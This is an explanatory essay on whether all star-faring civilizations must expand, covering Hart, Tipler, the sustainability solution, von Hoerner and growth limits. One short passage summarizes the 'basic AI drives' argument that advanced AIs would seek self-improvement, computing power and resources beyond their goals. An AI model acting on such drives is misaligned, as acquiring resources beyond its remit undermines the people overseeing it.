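# Slow-growth and self-restraint hypotheses as counterexamples to universal expansion

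## What the claim of universal expansion says, and what would refute it

The universal expansion thesis is the claim that every civilization that can spread to other stars will do so if it lasts long enough. It comes from the debate over the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no trace of extraterrestrial technology in a galaxy that has about a hundred billion stars and is some ten billion years old. If the thesis is true and such civilizations are common, some should have settled the solar system long ago. Several authors have answered that a long-lived civilization may slow its growth, stay small or never leave its home system. The best-known answer is the "sustainability solution" of Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum (2009), who proposed that we see no one because intelligent civilizations cannot sustain exponential or faster growth.

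### Fermi's question and Fact A

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, and his three companions understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. As Jones reported in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), one of them remembered talk on the way to lunch of a May 1950 New Yorker cartoon about aliens stealing the city's trash cans. Another, Herbert York, recalled Fermi estimating the chances of earthlike planets, life and high technology, and concluding that aliens should have visited Earth many times. York remembered much less clearly some explanations Fermi gave for their absence: interstellar flight might be impossible, civilizations might die too soon, or they might always judge the trip not worth the effort. The last explanation is an early self-restraint hypothesis, and later critics attacked its assumption that civilizations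 would always decide against the trip.

Whether Fermi saw a paradox here is disputed. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argued that Fermi doubted only the feasibility of interstellar travel, and that the phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977. But Gray's quotation from York's letter leaves out the sentence just before it, about visitors who ought to have come. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that the history of the name does not affect whether the problem is real.

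Most of the later literature responds to Michael Hart's argument in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart began from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Past visits are compatible with Fact A as long as nobody stayed. Hart reasoned that if there had been intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled it, as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

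This works only if settling the Galaxy takes little time compared with the Galaxy's age. Hart assumed that ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, that the first expeditions go to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and that each colony later sends out its own. If nobody pauses between trips, the roughly spherical frontier expands outward by a tenth of a light-year every year and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If colonies wait about as long between voyages as a voyage lasts, the time doubles. Hart rounded this up to two million years, which is one five-thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Anyone who explains Fact A by lack of time must therefore suppose that the first star-faring species took 5,000 of these two-million-year periods to appear and that humans appeared less than one period later.

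Hart's travellers were mainly living beings. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, replaced them with machines in a 1980 paper that also appeared in Catalan, as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981) ("Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist"). Tipler's self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft with roughly human intelligence. It brakes in the outer part of a new star system, mines asteroids or comets, builds copies of itself and its rocket, and sends them on to the next stars. With stars five light-years apart and a cruising speed of a twentieth of light speed, each flight takes a century. If building takes another century, each step takes 200 years and the probes cover the Galaxy in about four million years. With 1980-era rockets they need about 300 million years, still a small part of the time available. The makers pay only for the first few probes,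 which Tipler priced at about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

In Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), a collection of readers' letters with Tipler's reply, the radio astronomer Frank Drake calculated that one mission at a tenth of light speed would take as much energy as the United States produces in a century. Tipler answered that Drake's estimate was a hundred to a thousand times too high, and that slow probes would do. Another correspondent, Jonathan Katz, pointed out that nobody had any idea how to make a machine that reproduces itself from rock. That objection is weaker now, since Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites a 2022 argument that such machines are imminent. Drake also complained more generally of Tipler's "readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". Easier travel does not answer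 that complaint, because the claim of universal expansion also needs a reason why civilizations that can expand would do so.

### Why expansion might serve almost any goal

The usual argument is that expansion serves many different goals. Tipler (2007) wrote in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that "almost any motivation we can imagine" would lead a capable species to launch its one probe. A species that wants to talk to others could send radio signals to star after star for thousands of years, or launch a probe whose descendants will visit every system and study the empty ones too. A species that only wants to survive must plan for the death of its star; the Sun will engulf the Earth within about six billion years.

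Research on artificial intelligence has produced a general form of this reasoning. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-improvement, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a similar view under the name instrumental convergence. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* defines this as the idea that a few goals are useful steps towards almost all possible final goals, so advanced AIs with very different final goals will pursue the same few. Omohundro has used the example of a robot that cares only about chess. It would want more computing power to improve its play, money to buy that power, and any unused resources in space that it learned of.

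According to the argument for universal expansion, a civilization has the same reasons to expand whether it is devoted to science, art or prayer. Matter and energy help with nearly anything it might want, and almost all of both lies outside its home system. A second home would protect against disaster at the first. With self-replicating probes, it would need few resources to reach other systems.

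A civilization can have a reason to launch and a stronger reason not to. Omohundro's definition allows for this, since a drive is a tendency that operates only when nothing counteracts it. The size of the gain also depends on the goal. A civilization that wants as much computation as possible always gains from another star, whereas one that wants a fixed population to live well gains little until its own star begins to fail, and then it needs only one new home. Drake made much the same point when he imagined extraterrestrials "living a good life in their own planetary system, in huge numbers". Instrumental convergence therefore supports a presumption that civilizations expand, strongest for those with open-ended goals, but it does not show that all of them must.

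### Growth, expansion and visibility

Drake's extraterrestrials live in huge numbers and stay at home, a combination that is easy to overlook when "growth" and "expansion" mean the same thing. From here on, growth means an increase in population, resource use or energy use, wherever it takes place. Expansion means the lasting spread of a civilization or its machines to other star systems, whether or not each settlement grows.

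The Kardashev scale, proposed by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev in 1964, ranks civilizations by the power they command. In its usual modern form, a Type I civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilization the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization the output of its galaxy. A civilization could therefore grow to Type II without expanding to other stars. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, put the output of a sunlike star at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity's energy generation at around 10¹³ watts. Humanity could thus multiply its energy supply some forty trillion times, or about 45 doublings, using only the Sun. At the recent pace that Wright and colleagues report, one doubling in 30 years, this would take some 1,400 years.

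Expansion is also possible with very little growth. A probe that makes a few copies and then sits idle in an asteroid belt adds almost nothing to its makers' energy use, yet its descendants can reach every star in the Galaxy.

A civilization that collects most of a star's light must give the energy off again as waste heat, which would show in the infrared, so even a Type II civilization that stays at its own star might be conspicuous. A galaxy full of such civilizations would look strange from very far away, and Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) reported that a search of 100,000 galaxies had not found one. That result is evidence against Type III energy use, but it has little bearing on quiet probes, and in Kipping's model of expansion across the universe the spreading regions need not give off any observable sign. Fact A is evidence that nobody has settled here, but it is compatible with any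 number of large civilizations that stay at their own stars.

### Three strengths of the claim

Authors who write that civilizations expand may mean any of three things, and each takes different evidence to refute.

| Version of the claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every capable, long-lived civilization expands | One that could expand and never does |
| Most of them expand | A fair sample in which half or more never do |
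| In any large population of them, at least one expands | A large population in which none ever does |

The top row is the universal expansion thesis, which Tipler came close to stating outright in 2007. He argued that all intelligent species will want to survive, so all will eventually develop space travel and colonize their own star system, after which "nothing can stop their expansion into interstellar space". The death of a star only gives a species a reason to move, not to keep expanding. Tipler's further reason was that survival requires turning matter into energy, so any fixed limit on how much matter life may convert would eventually doom it. He thought even a galactic government would have to let the expansion continue. This reason applies only to a species that intends to survive forever, and it doesn't require fast expansion, since a species with modest needs could live off a single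 sunlike star for billions of years.

In his 1980 paper, he made a much weaker claim. He expected the urge to disperse in at least some intelligent species, and in at least some groups within a species, and he noted that a single self-replicating machine would be enough. Hart did not need the universal version either. He allowed that our descendants might meet a few advanced civilizations that never chose to travel between the stars, though he thought there would be few or possibly none. The case against widespread extraterrestrial life has therefore rested mainly on the "at least one" version, even where its proponents wrote as if every civilization must expand.

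Kipping calculates that expanding waves of probes would have reached half the universe by now if they started more often than about once per million galaxies. This assumes that the waves could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and that they travel at a tenth of light speed. At nearly the speed of light, once per billion galaxies would be enough.

### Refuting the thesis and explaining the silence

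A single restrained civilization would refute the claim that all civilizations expand, even if a million others did expand. But restraint can explain why we see no other civilizations only if it is nearly universal, because one expanding civilization could fill the Galaxy. Hart made this objection to all explanations based on alien motives, which he thought would have to hold for every species at every stage of its history.

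A little arithmetic shows how quickly the second job becomes hard. Let N be the number of capable civilizations that have ever lived in the Galaxy, and let p be the chance that any one of them begins a lasting expansion at some point in its history. If the civilizations are independent of one another, the chance that none of them ever expands is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN), for small p.

If ten civilizations each independently have a 90 percent chance of holding back for good, there is about a 35 percent chance that all of them do and the Galaxy stays empty, so restraint is a reasonable explanation. With 10,000 civilizations, a number Hart used for illustration, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, even if each has a 99.9 percent chance of holding back. For an even chance of an empty Galaxy, each would need about a 99.993 percent chance of holding back.

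Michael Gerver, another of the *Physics Today* correspondents, found such numbers easy to believe. He noted how hard it is to raise thirty billion dollars for research that would bring benefits in ten or twenty years, and thought that fewer than one species in ten billion might spend that much on a project with benefits ten thousand years away. On that estimate, every habitable planet in the Galaxy might have its own intelligent species and none would have launched a probe. But Gerver's evidence comes from one species' budgets over a few decades, while p covers everyone who might ever launch a probe, over millions of years. The formula also assumes that civilizations choose independently. If they all hold back for a shared reason, such as a danger that each of them discovers, the chance of a silent Galaxy can be far higher.

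Gray pointed out that the link between expansion and Fact A also assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy fills quickly, that the Earth would be among the settled worlds, and that settlement would last for millions or billions of years. If any of these assumptions is false, Fact A can hold even though some civilization expanded, and restraint is less needed as an explanation.

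A counterexample to universal expansion must be a civilization that is able to expand, lasts, and shows self-restraint, which means staying below the growth or expansion it could achieve, by choice or by rule. A civilization that lacks the means to expand or destroys itself first does not qualify. Humanity is not yet a test case, because its fastest probes need on the order of 100,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest stars, as Wright and colleagues note, and would lose power long before then.

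Nobody has observed a civilization that meets these conditions, or any extraterrestrial civilization at all. The slow-growth and self-restraint hypotheses are therefore candidate counterexamples, because they describe civilizations that would refute the thesis if they existed. A coherent description is enough to refute the claim that expansion follows necessarily from intelligence or from having goals, but refuting the weaker claim that capable civilizations do in fact expand requires a real case. Even then, a defender could reply that the civilization had not lasted "long enough", so the thesis needs a deadline before any observation can count against it. One possible deadline is Tipler's slowest crossing time of 300 million years, since a civilization that has had working probes for that long and still keeps to its own star has had time to send them throughout the galaxy.

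## The sustainability solution to the Fermi paradox

The best-known candidate for a counterexample to universal expansion is in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009). Hart had concluded from the absence of extraterrestrials in our solar system that no other civilization exists in the Galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum concluded from the same evidence only that no civilization has sustained fast growth across the Galaxy.

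"The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox" starts from two observations about human populations. When they grow exponentially, the growth is often, and perhaps always, unsustainable. Some populations have never grown exponentially, though their members are just as intelligent. The first observation suggests that fast growth ends, and the second suggests that an intelligent species can do without it.

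### The classic argument and the revised one

Haqq-Misra and Baum state the Fermi paradox as a syllogism, then replace it with one that applies only to fast-growing civilizations.

| | Classic argument | Revised argument |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | If other civilizations exist, they are probably here | If a faster-growth civilization exists, it is here |
| Second premise | If they are probably here, we probably observe them | If it is here, we observe it |
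| Observation | It is not the case that we probably observe them | We do not observe it |
| Conclusion | They are not probably here, so they do not exist | It is not here, so it does not exist |

The form of the classic argument comes from Robert Freitas, who argued in 1985 that there is no Fermi paradox because nobody knows whether the observation in the third row is true. A messenger probe a few metres long could be sitting unnoticed in the asteroid belt. Haqq-Misra and Baum call the classic argument logically invalid for this reason, and they admit that their own version has the same defect. Strictly speaking, the argument is valid but has an unproved premise. Even an empty solar system would not refute the claim that "they are probably here", as the classic argument assumes, because probable things sometimes fail to happen. The silence can therefore make other civilizations less likely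 without showing that there are none.

The revised argument leaves room for slower-growth civilizations, which may exist without having reached us. Its first premise is too strong, because a fast-growing civilization may be too young to have reached us. Humanity, for example, has grown fast for centuries without reaching another star. At the end of their paper, Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude more carefully that other civilizations have not sustained exponential growth throughout the Galaxy.

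"The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox" gives no rate that separates faster growth from slower growth. A slower-growth civilization is one that spreads slowly enough that it need not have filled the Galaxy by now. Suppose a civilization began to spread a billion years ago from a star 30,000 light-years away. If it has not yet reached us, its frontier has advanced by less than 30 light-years per million years on average. With stars five light-years apart, that is at most about one step every 170,000 years.

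Hart's scenario, which Haqq-Misra and Baum quote as an example of exponential growth, is not exponential. A frontier that moves outward at constant speed encloses a volume that grows with the cube of time, so the yearly percentage gain keeps falling. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow for this by writing "exponential or other faster-growth", but their evidence from Earth is mostly about exponential growth.

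### Two ways for fast growth to end

The central premise of "The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox" is that resource consumption cannot sustainably grow faster than resource production. Because the Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, production cannot keep rising, so a civilization that depends on the Earth cannot increase its consumption exponentially forever. Eventually it must either shift to slower growth or collapse.

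A civilization that slows down may keep all its technology, including the means to settle other systems. Some civilizations may have grown slowly from the start. Collapse could affect a single planet, a planetary system or a whole galaxy, and a smaller population may survive it.

Haqq-Misra and Baum therefore allow for interstellar settlement. A slower-growth civilization may be settling other stars now but not have reached us yet. Another may have filled the Galaxy long ago. As Haqq-Misra and Baum explained in *Where Have All the Aliens Gone?* (2010), an article in the magazine Sky & Telescope, a civilization that spreads at one percent of light speed could occupy the Galaxy in ten million years. With no new resources to take, it might then fall apart. Its rise and fall would be so brief, compared with the age of the Galaxy, that we would probably miss them. We might still find the ruins,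 which they call a civilization graveyard, but ruins are much harder to notice.

This explanation works for a few galactic empires but less well for many. An empire that lasts ten million years exists for a thousandth of the Galaxy's history, so we have about one chance in a thousand of living at the same time. With a thousand such empires at random times, the chance that none exists at a given moment falls to about 37 percent. The explanation also requires that none of them left anything in the solar system that we have recognized.

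A civilization could also fill the Galaxy quickly, then slow down and survive, in which case it would still be here. Haqq-Misra and Baum grant that this is possible in principle and reply that it has apparently not happened, since we observe no such civilization. But they set out to explain why we observe none, and their argument about resources gives no reason why a civilization that had filled the Galaxy could not slow down.

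They also leave open where the limits lie. Perhaps a civilization only has to stop growing exponentially once it has colonized its own planetary system. Humanity would need some 45 doublings of its energy supply to use the whole output of the Sun, and a civilization far short of that point would already have enough energy to launch probes. Such a limit on growth would therefore not prevent expansion.

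### What the silence implies for humanity

If fast growth is unsustainable for civilizations in general, it may be unsustainable for ours. Haqq-Misra and Baum use the label "Need-SD" for the proposition that humanity needs to move to sustainable development to avoid collapse. Avoiding collapse would be their top priority, but they keep that judgement separate from the proposition.

"The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox" gives several reasons why the silence does not prove Need-SD, the claim that sustainable development is necessary to prevent collapse. The limits to growth may lie beyond a single planet, and sustained exponential growth may be possible even if nobody in the Galaxy has managed it. The paper adds that an asteroid could destroy a civilization that lives sustainably. This last reason does not count against Need-SD, because it shows that sustainable development may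 not be enough to prevent collapse, not that it is unnecessary.

They do think that the silence makes Need-SD more likely, because there is some chance that the unsustainability of fast growth is the cause of the silence. Bayes' rule makes the reasoning more exact. Let U be the hypothesis that fast growth is unsustainable for civilizations in general, and let E be the silence. Then

P(U | E) / P(not-U | E) = [P(U) / P(not-U)] × [P(E | U) / P(E | not-U)].

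The silence raises the probability of U if silence is more likely when U is true than when U is false. Someone who starts with even odds, and thinks silence is 90 percent likely if U is true and 60 percent likely if it is false, should raise the probability of U from 50 to 60 percent. Someone who starts with the same odds but believes that life is extremely rare expects silence in either case, say with probabilities of 99 and 98 percent, and ends at 50.3 percent. The change is in the direction Haqq-Misra and Baum describe, but its size depends on how well rival explanations account for the silence. Need-SD also doesn't follow from U, since U could be true because of limits that humanity will not reach for a thousand years.

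In *The Grass of the Universe*, the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan (2025) uses the sustainability solution to rethink the "technosphere", the planet-wide network of technology that humans have built. Cyanobacteria once filled the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen, a waste product that poisoned much of the life of the time. Human industry may be repeating this with carbon dioxide. Likavčan suggests that a technosphere can last only if its inputs and wastes fit the cycles of the living planet, and that successful technospheres therefore "fold back into biospheres".

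Likavčan considers sustainability too narrow a goal because it concerns human needs. He prefers habitability, a planet's capacity to support complex life of the kind found on Earth, and ranks "genesity" higher still. Genesity is a planet's capacity to give rise to new forms of life of any kind, possibly including machines.

Likavčan calls the idea about technospheres a speculative corollary. It offers a possible counterexample to universal expansion by describing what a mature, restrained civilization might be like, but it goes beyond the original hypothesis. Likavčan writes that the sustainability solution rules out civilizations that colonize solar systems or galaxies, whereas Haqq-Misra and Baum allow for both.

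### Von Hoerner's population explosion

The German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner had already combined limits to growth with Fermi's question in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), which Haqq-Misra and Baum cite. He worked alongside Frank Drake at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, and was alarmed by human population growth.

In 1972 there were 3.73 billion people, and their number was rising by 2 percent a year. Von Hoerner noted that over the previous 2,000 years the percentage itself had risen in step with the population. If the growth rate is a₀N, where N is the population and a₀ a constant, then

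dN/dt = a₀N², and so N(t) = 1 / [a₀(t∞ − t)].

Von Hoerner's population curve becomes infinite at a finite date, t∞, whereas an exponential curve never does. With a₀ equal to 5 × 10⁻¹² per year, t∞ was 54 years after 1972, in 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had used the same kind of curve in 1960 and named the day as Friday, November 13, 2026. Von Hoerner expected something to break down within two generations, rather than the population becoming infinite.

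Emigration could not prevent it, since ships would have had to carry off 200,000 people a day just to keep the population level. Even perfect technology would only delay it briefly. If a population grows by 2 percent a year and its new planets become as crowded as the old one, the volume of settled space must grow at the same rate. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius R, so the radius must increase by 0.02R/3 a year. At a radius of 150 light-years, the frontier would have to move at the speed of light.

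Von Hoerner estimated that such a sphere contains 30,000 habitable planets, which a population growing at 2 percent a year would fill in about 500 years. His stellar density of 0.06 stars per cubic parsec should give closer to 2,000 planets, which would fill in under 400 years, so his point is slightly stronger. Colin McInnes later called this kind of ceiling the "light cage limit".

Von Hoerner also thought that every species would face overcrowding before it could build starships, because it would discover bacteria, and so learn to prevent early deaths, long before it mastered interstellar flight. Every civilization would therefore have to solve its population problem at home. It would also have to avoid destroying itself and, he believed, deal with genetic decline once medicine had weakened natural selection. The civilizations that survived might be so stable and regimented that they no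 longer wanted, or allowed, any ambitious project.

This stagnation was one of his three answers to the silence. The others were that life or intelligence is rare and that civilizations lose interest in technology. He hoped he was wrong about stagnation and that radio contact between civilizations might prevent it.

Von Hoerner's survivors are more restrained than the slower-growth civilizations of Haqq-Misra and Baum, which may still travel. His explanation also works only if survival affects every civilization in the same way. This leaves it open to the charge of monocultural fallacy, the mistake of explaining the silence by a behaviour that every culture of every species would have to share. He conceded that civilizations may have reasons for interstellar travel unrelated to crowding.

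### World population and the !Kung San

The population explosion forecast for November 2026 did not happen. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use*, had already compared the forecast with later data. According to von Hoerner's curve, the population should have been about 25 billion by the time they wrote, but it was about 7.5 billion. The growth rate had been falling since the 1970s, and they attributed the continuing decline to economic and social changes that lead people to have fewer children.

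Haqq-Misra and Baum used slowing population growth as evidence that humanity might be moving to sustainable development. In 2009 they cited a 2004 United Nations projection that the world's population would peak at around 9 billion in about 2075. The UN's 2024 revision projects a later and higher peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990.

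The UN has also become more confident that the world's population will peak. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the probability of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. The Austrian newspaper Kurier still reported the projected peak of 10.3 billion in July 2026, in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) ("World population").

Growth may end sooner. In August 2026 the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author published a model in which the world population peaks at 9 billion in 2056. They found fertility still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilization in any of them, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) ("New study: global fertility may fall below replacement level for the first time in 2026, with the population peak brought forward to 2056").

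The 2009 paper was therefore right about the direction, though the UN now expects over a billion more people at the peak. This is good evidence that a technological species can stop growing in number without a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence for the argument about resources, because birth rates fell for social reasons rather than because food ran out. We can also infer little from a few decades of falling fertility about a civilization that has to last for millions of years. If fertility stays below replacement, the population keeps shrinking, so a long-lived civilization would eventually have to raise its fertility again. Mullan and Haqq-Misra mention the opposite danger, that a subpopulation that grows slightly faster can outnumber the rest within a few generations.

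Population is also only one kind of growth. World energy use rose by about 2 percent a year between 1975 and 2015, while population growth was slowing. At that rate, energy use doubles every 35 years.

Haqq-Misra and Baum cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari in southern Africa as a people that did not grow exponentially in the first place. Their source is a 1985 chapter by the anthropologist Richard Lee, and they give no growth figures of their own. The example shows that intelligence alone does not produce exponential growth, since the !Kung San are as intelligent as anyone else. But the !Kung San cannot reach other stars, so the example does not show that a civilization with that ability would hold back. Haqq-Misra and Baum also do not establish whether choice or a harsh environment kept the population down, and only choice would count as self-restraint.

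The example also gives some support to the case for universal expansion, because the slow growth of some peoples did not stop others from multiplying and spreading over most of the Earth. According to the Sky & Telescope article, humanity as a whole grew from about 1 million people to nearly 7 billion in 10,000 years.

### Easter Island

Haqq-Misra and Baum describe only one collapse, that of Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a Pacific island of 164 square kilometres that Polynesian voyagers had reached by about 1250. Citing Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* (2005), they write that resource exhaustion probably caused, or at least contributed to, a major fall in population. Supporters of this "ecocide" theory hold that about 15,000 islanders cut down the forest, ran short of food and turned to war and cannibalism in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated a population of 1,500 to 3,000,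 which would mean that only 10 to 20 percent had survived.

*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota et al., 2024) tested the theory with DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Collectors acquired eleven of them by 1877 and the other four in the 1930s. The radiocarbon dates range from 1670 to 1950, but the team thinks it unlikely that any of the islanders were born after the 1860s. Their DNA could therefore carry traces of a collapse in the 1600s while being largely free of the effects of later disasters.

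A crash leaves such traces because the next generations descend from few people and inherit many of the same stretches of DNA. From these patterns geneticists can estimate the effective population size, roughly the number of people who contribute children to the next generation, at different times in the past. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues made this estimate for the real genomes and then for simulated ones. Their simulated populations went through one bottleneck when settlers reached the island and, in some runs, another later. They varied the dates, the growth rate afterwards and the share of people who survived (10 percent, 50 percent or 100 percent, the last meaning no bottleneck), and ran each combination ten times. They compared the results with the real genomes and rejected a severe bottleneck in the 1600s.

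*Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) compared the radiocarbon record with several models of the island's population, including some in which environmental change affects it, and also found that the population was resilient. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues note that other researchers had also challenged the ecocide theory with evidence from human remains, archaeology and historical records, but that the theory has remained very popular.

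The islanders did lose their forest, but if their numbers held up, Easter Island is a case of people who used up an important resource and coped, which is closer to the first of Haqq-Misra and Baum's two outcomes than to the second. The documented crash came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population and smallpox killed most of the remainder, leaving an estimated 110 people. Haqq-Misra and Baum's main illustration therefore no longer supports the sustainability solution, although the solution does not depend on one island, and they refer to many other collapses in Diamond's book.

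### The missing mechanism of collapse

Better examples of collapse would still not show that fast growth has to end in collapse. Wright and colleagues ask for at least one plausible mechanism by which rapidly growing civilizations inevitably collapse. They agree that exponential growth soon reaches physical limits and find it reasonable that long-lived civilizations stabilize their populations. But they see no reason why a civilization that reaches a limit could not slow its growth.

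It is also unclear why a collapse would be permanent. Many civilizations have collapsed on Earth while humanity as a whole kept growing. Suppose that a species rebuilds every 10,000 years, and that each time it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding a lasting settlement around another star before it collapses again. In 100 million years it makes 10,000 attempts, and the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 22,000. Collapse can explain the silence only if it is so severe that almost no species recovers, or if it nearly always comes before the first lasting settlement.

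Collapse is less of a threat once a second settlement exists. Wright and colleagues point out that a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could repopulate the Earth after a disaster, and that colonies around other stars would survive even the loss of the home system. Some colonies may die out, but expansion continues as long as colonies usually launch successful new ones first.

Heat is the most concrete candidate for a mechanism. Nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, whatever the source, and its planet has to radiate that heat into space. Von Hoerner had already calculated a limit on energy use. The power a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1.2 percent more heat raises the Earth's temperature by 0.3 percent, or about 1 °C. He thought more warming than this would be dangerous, so he set the limit at 2.1 × 10¹⁵ watts,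 317 times the energy use of his day. At the 7 percent annual growth then usual in Western countries, the world would reach that limit in about 2050.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated the calculation with world data and growth rates of 2 to 2.6 percent. They found that direct heating would contribute substantially to climate change by about 2260. By about 2400 it would warm the Earth by some 12 °C, which they consider near the limit of what people can physically endure. Solar power would avoid some of the added heat, but the collectors would have to cover an unreasonably large part of the planet.

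Heating can force a civilization to stop increasing its energy use on its planet, but it does not make collapse inevitable. It builds up over centuries, so people can measure it and stop the growth in time. Mullan and Haqq-Misra use "doomsday" to mean a date by which something has to change, not necessarily a disaster. People could also move their industry into space. Wright and colleagues estimated that if energy use keeps doubling every 30 years, in about 400 years humanity will be using as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. They concluded that growth on the Earth must stop within a few centuries, but that the limits will become far wider as humanity moves into space. According to Likavčan, Ćirković similarly considers Dyson spheres, swarms of structures that collect a star's light, a better path to sustainability than giving up exponential growth.

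Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a more general mechanism in 2022, which Likavčan also describes. They consider civilizations whose population and energy use would become infinite in a finite time, as on von Hoerner's curve, unless something interrupted the growth. A civilization may avoid such a crisis or recover from it, only to succumb to a later one. Repeated crises make collapse more likely, an outcome that Wong and Bartlett call "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilization gives up unlimited growth. Wong and Bartlett allow that a few civilizations might survive their crises and expand. The human population left von Hoerner's curve half a century ago without collapsing.

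Haqq-Misra and Baum's best reply to Wright and colleagues is that their argument does not depend on collapse being inevitable. They proposed two outcomes, and a civilization that meets a limit and slows down is an example of the first. They invited the objection by calling the possibility of inevitable collapse the essence of their idea in a plain-language summary, *The 'Sustainability Solution' to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). The argument in the paper itself requires only that fast growth ends, which physical limits make hard to deny.

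But this reply makes the silence harder to explain. If civilizations are common and most of them slow down without collapsing, the Galaxy should contain many that are old, stable and technically advanced. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves say that such civilizations may be able to settle other stars. A limit on growth at home does not explain why they wouldn't, or why they would spread so slowly that none has arrived.

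## Why an end to exponential growth need not end the spread between stars

Exponential growth on a planet, around a star or across a galaxy has to stop soon by astronomical standards. But settling new stars takes hardly any growth, so a civilization could stop growing at home and still fill the Galaxy.

### How soon growth reaches its limits

When Kardashev drew up his scale of civilizations in 1964, he assumed that humanity's energy use would grow by 1 percent a year. At that rate, it would equal the output of the Sun after 3,200 years and the output of 100 billion stars after 5,800. He saw no reason for growth to slow substantially (passage quoted in Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024, *Projections of Earth's technosphere*). Growth has so far been faster than he assumed, averaging 2.14 percent a year from 1964 to 2024 (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential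 Growth*).

The time to any limit of this kind depends on a logarithm. If energy use starts at D₀ and grows at a constant rate r, it reaches a level D after

t = k / r, where k = ln(D / D₀).

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that k is 30.6 for the Sun's output, which allows about 3,060 years of growth at 1 percent. A bigger resource adds little time. A star ten times as bright as the Sun would add only 2.3 to k, or 230 years at the same rate.

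A planet overheats much sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith define a "Kelvin limit" at which waste heat from sources such as fusion would raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They put k at about 10, so the limit is 1,000 years away at 1 percent annual growth. If all energy use grew at 15 percent a year, as AI's electricity use recently has, the limit would be 67 years away. Their value of k fits a planet without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the Earth's actual surface temperature lowers k to about 9.3, which brings the limit 70 years closer at 1 percent.

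Warming would endanger people long before the oceans boiled, and Mullan and Haqq-Misra set their limit at 12 °C. A civilization that relied on fusion or other non-solar sources would reach that limit at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 1,100 times what humanity uses now. Growth of 2.14 percent a year would take it there in about 330 years, and slowing to 1 percent would only delay this to 700 years. Perfectly black solar collectors would allow 6.9 × 10¹⁶ watts for the same warming, but they would have to cover about 40 percent of the planet and would add little more than a century at 1 percent growth.

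This limit applies to one planet. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in a follow-up also called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, suggest that waste heat could drive a civilization to spread out, because heat is easier to get rid of over a larger volume. That would be a reason to move industry into space, though not necessarily to another star.

### The light cage

Kardashev's figure for 100 billion stars has a different problem. His civilization would have to go from using one star's output to using a galaxy's in 2,600 years, but the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so not even light could cross it in that time. Mullan and Haqq-Misra found the same problem when they assumed growth of 2.6 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would use the Sun's whole output by 3140 and would have to take over the Galaxy by 4030. They concluded that going from the Sun's output to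 the Galaxy's must take at least a thousand to ten thousand times longer.

Suppose that a civilization's frontier moves outward in every direction at a constant speed v. After t years it encloses a sphere of radius vt. If each unit of volume contains the same amount of resources, ρ, the total is

Q = (4/3)πρv³t³, and so (dQ/dt) / Q = 3/t.

The sustainable growth rate is therefore 3/t. It is 1 percent a year after 300 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000. The ships' speed cancels out, so faster ships give a civilization more resources at any given date but do not raise this rate.

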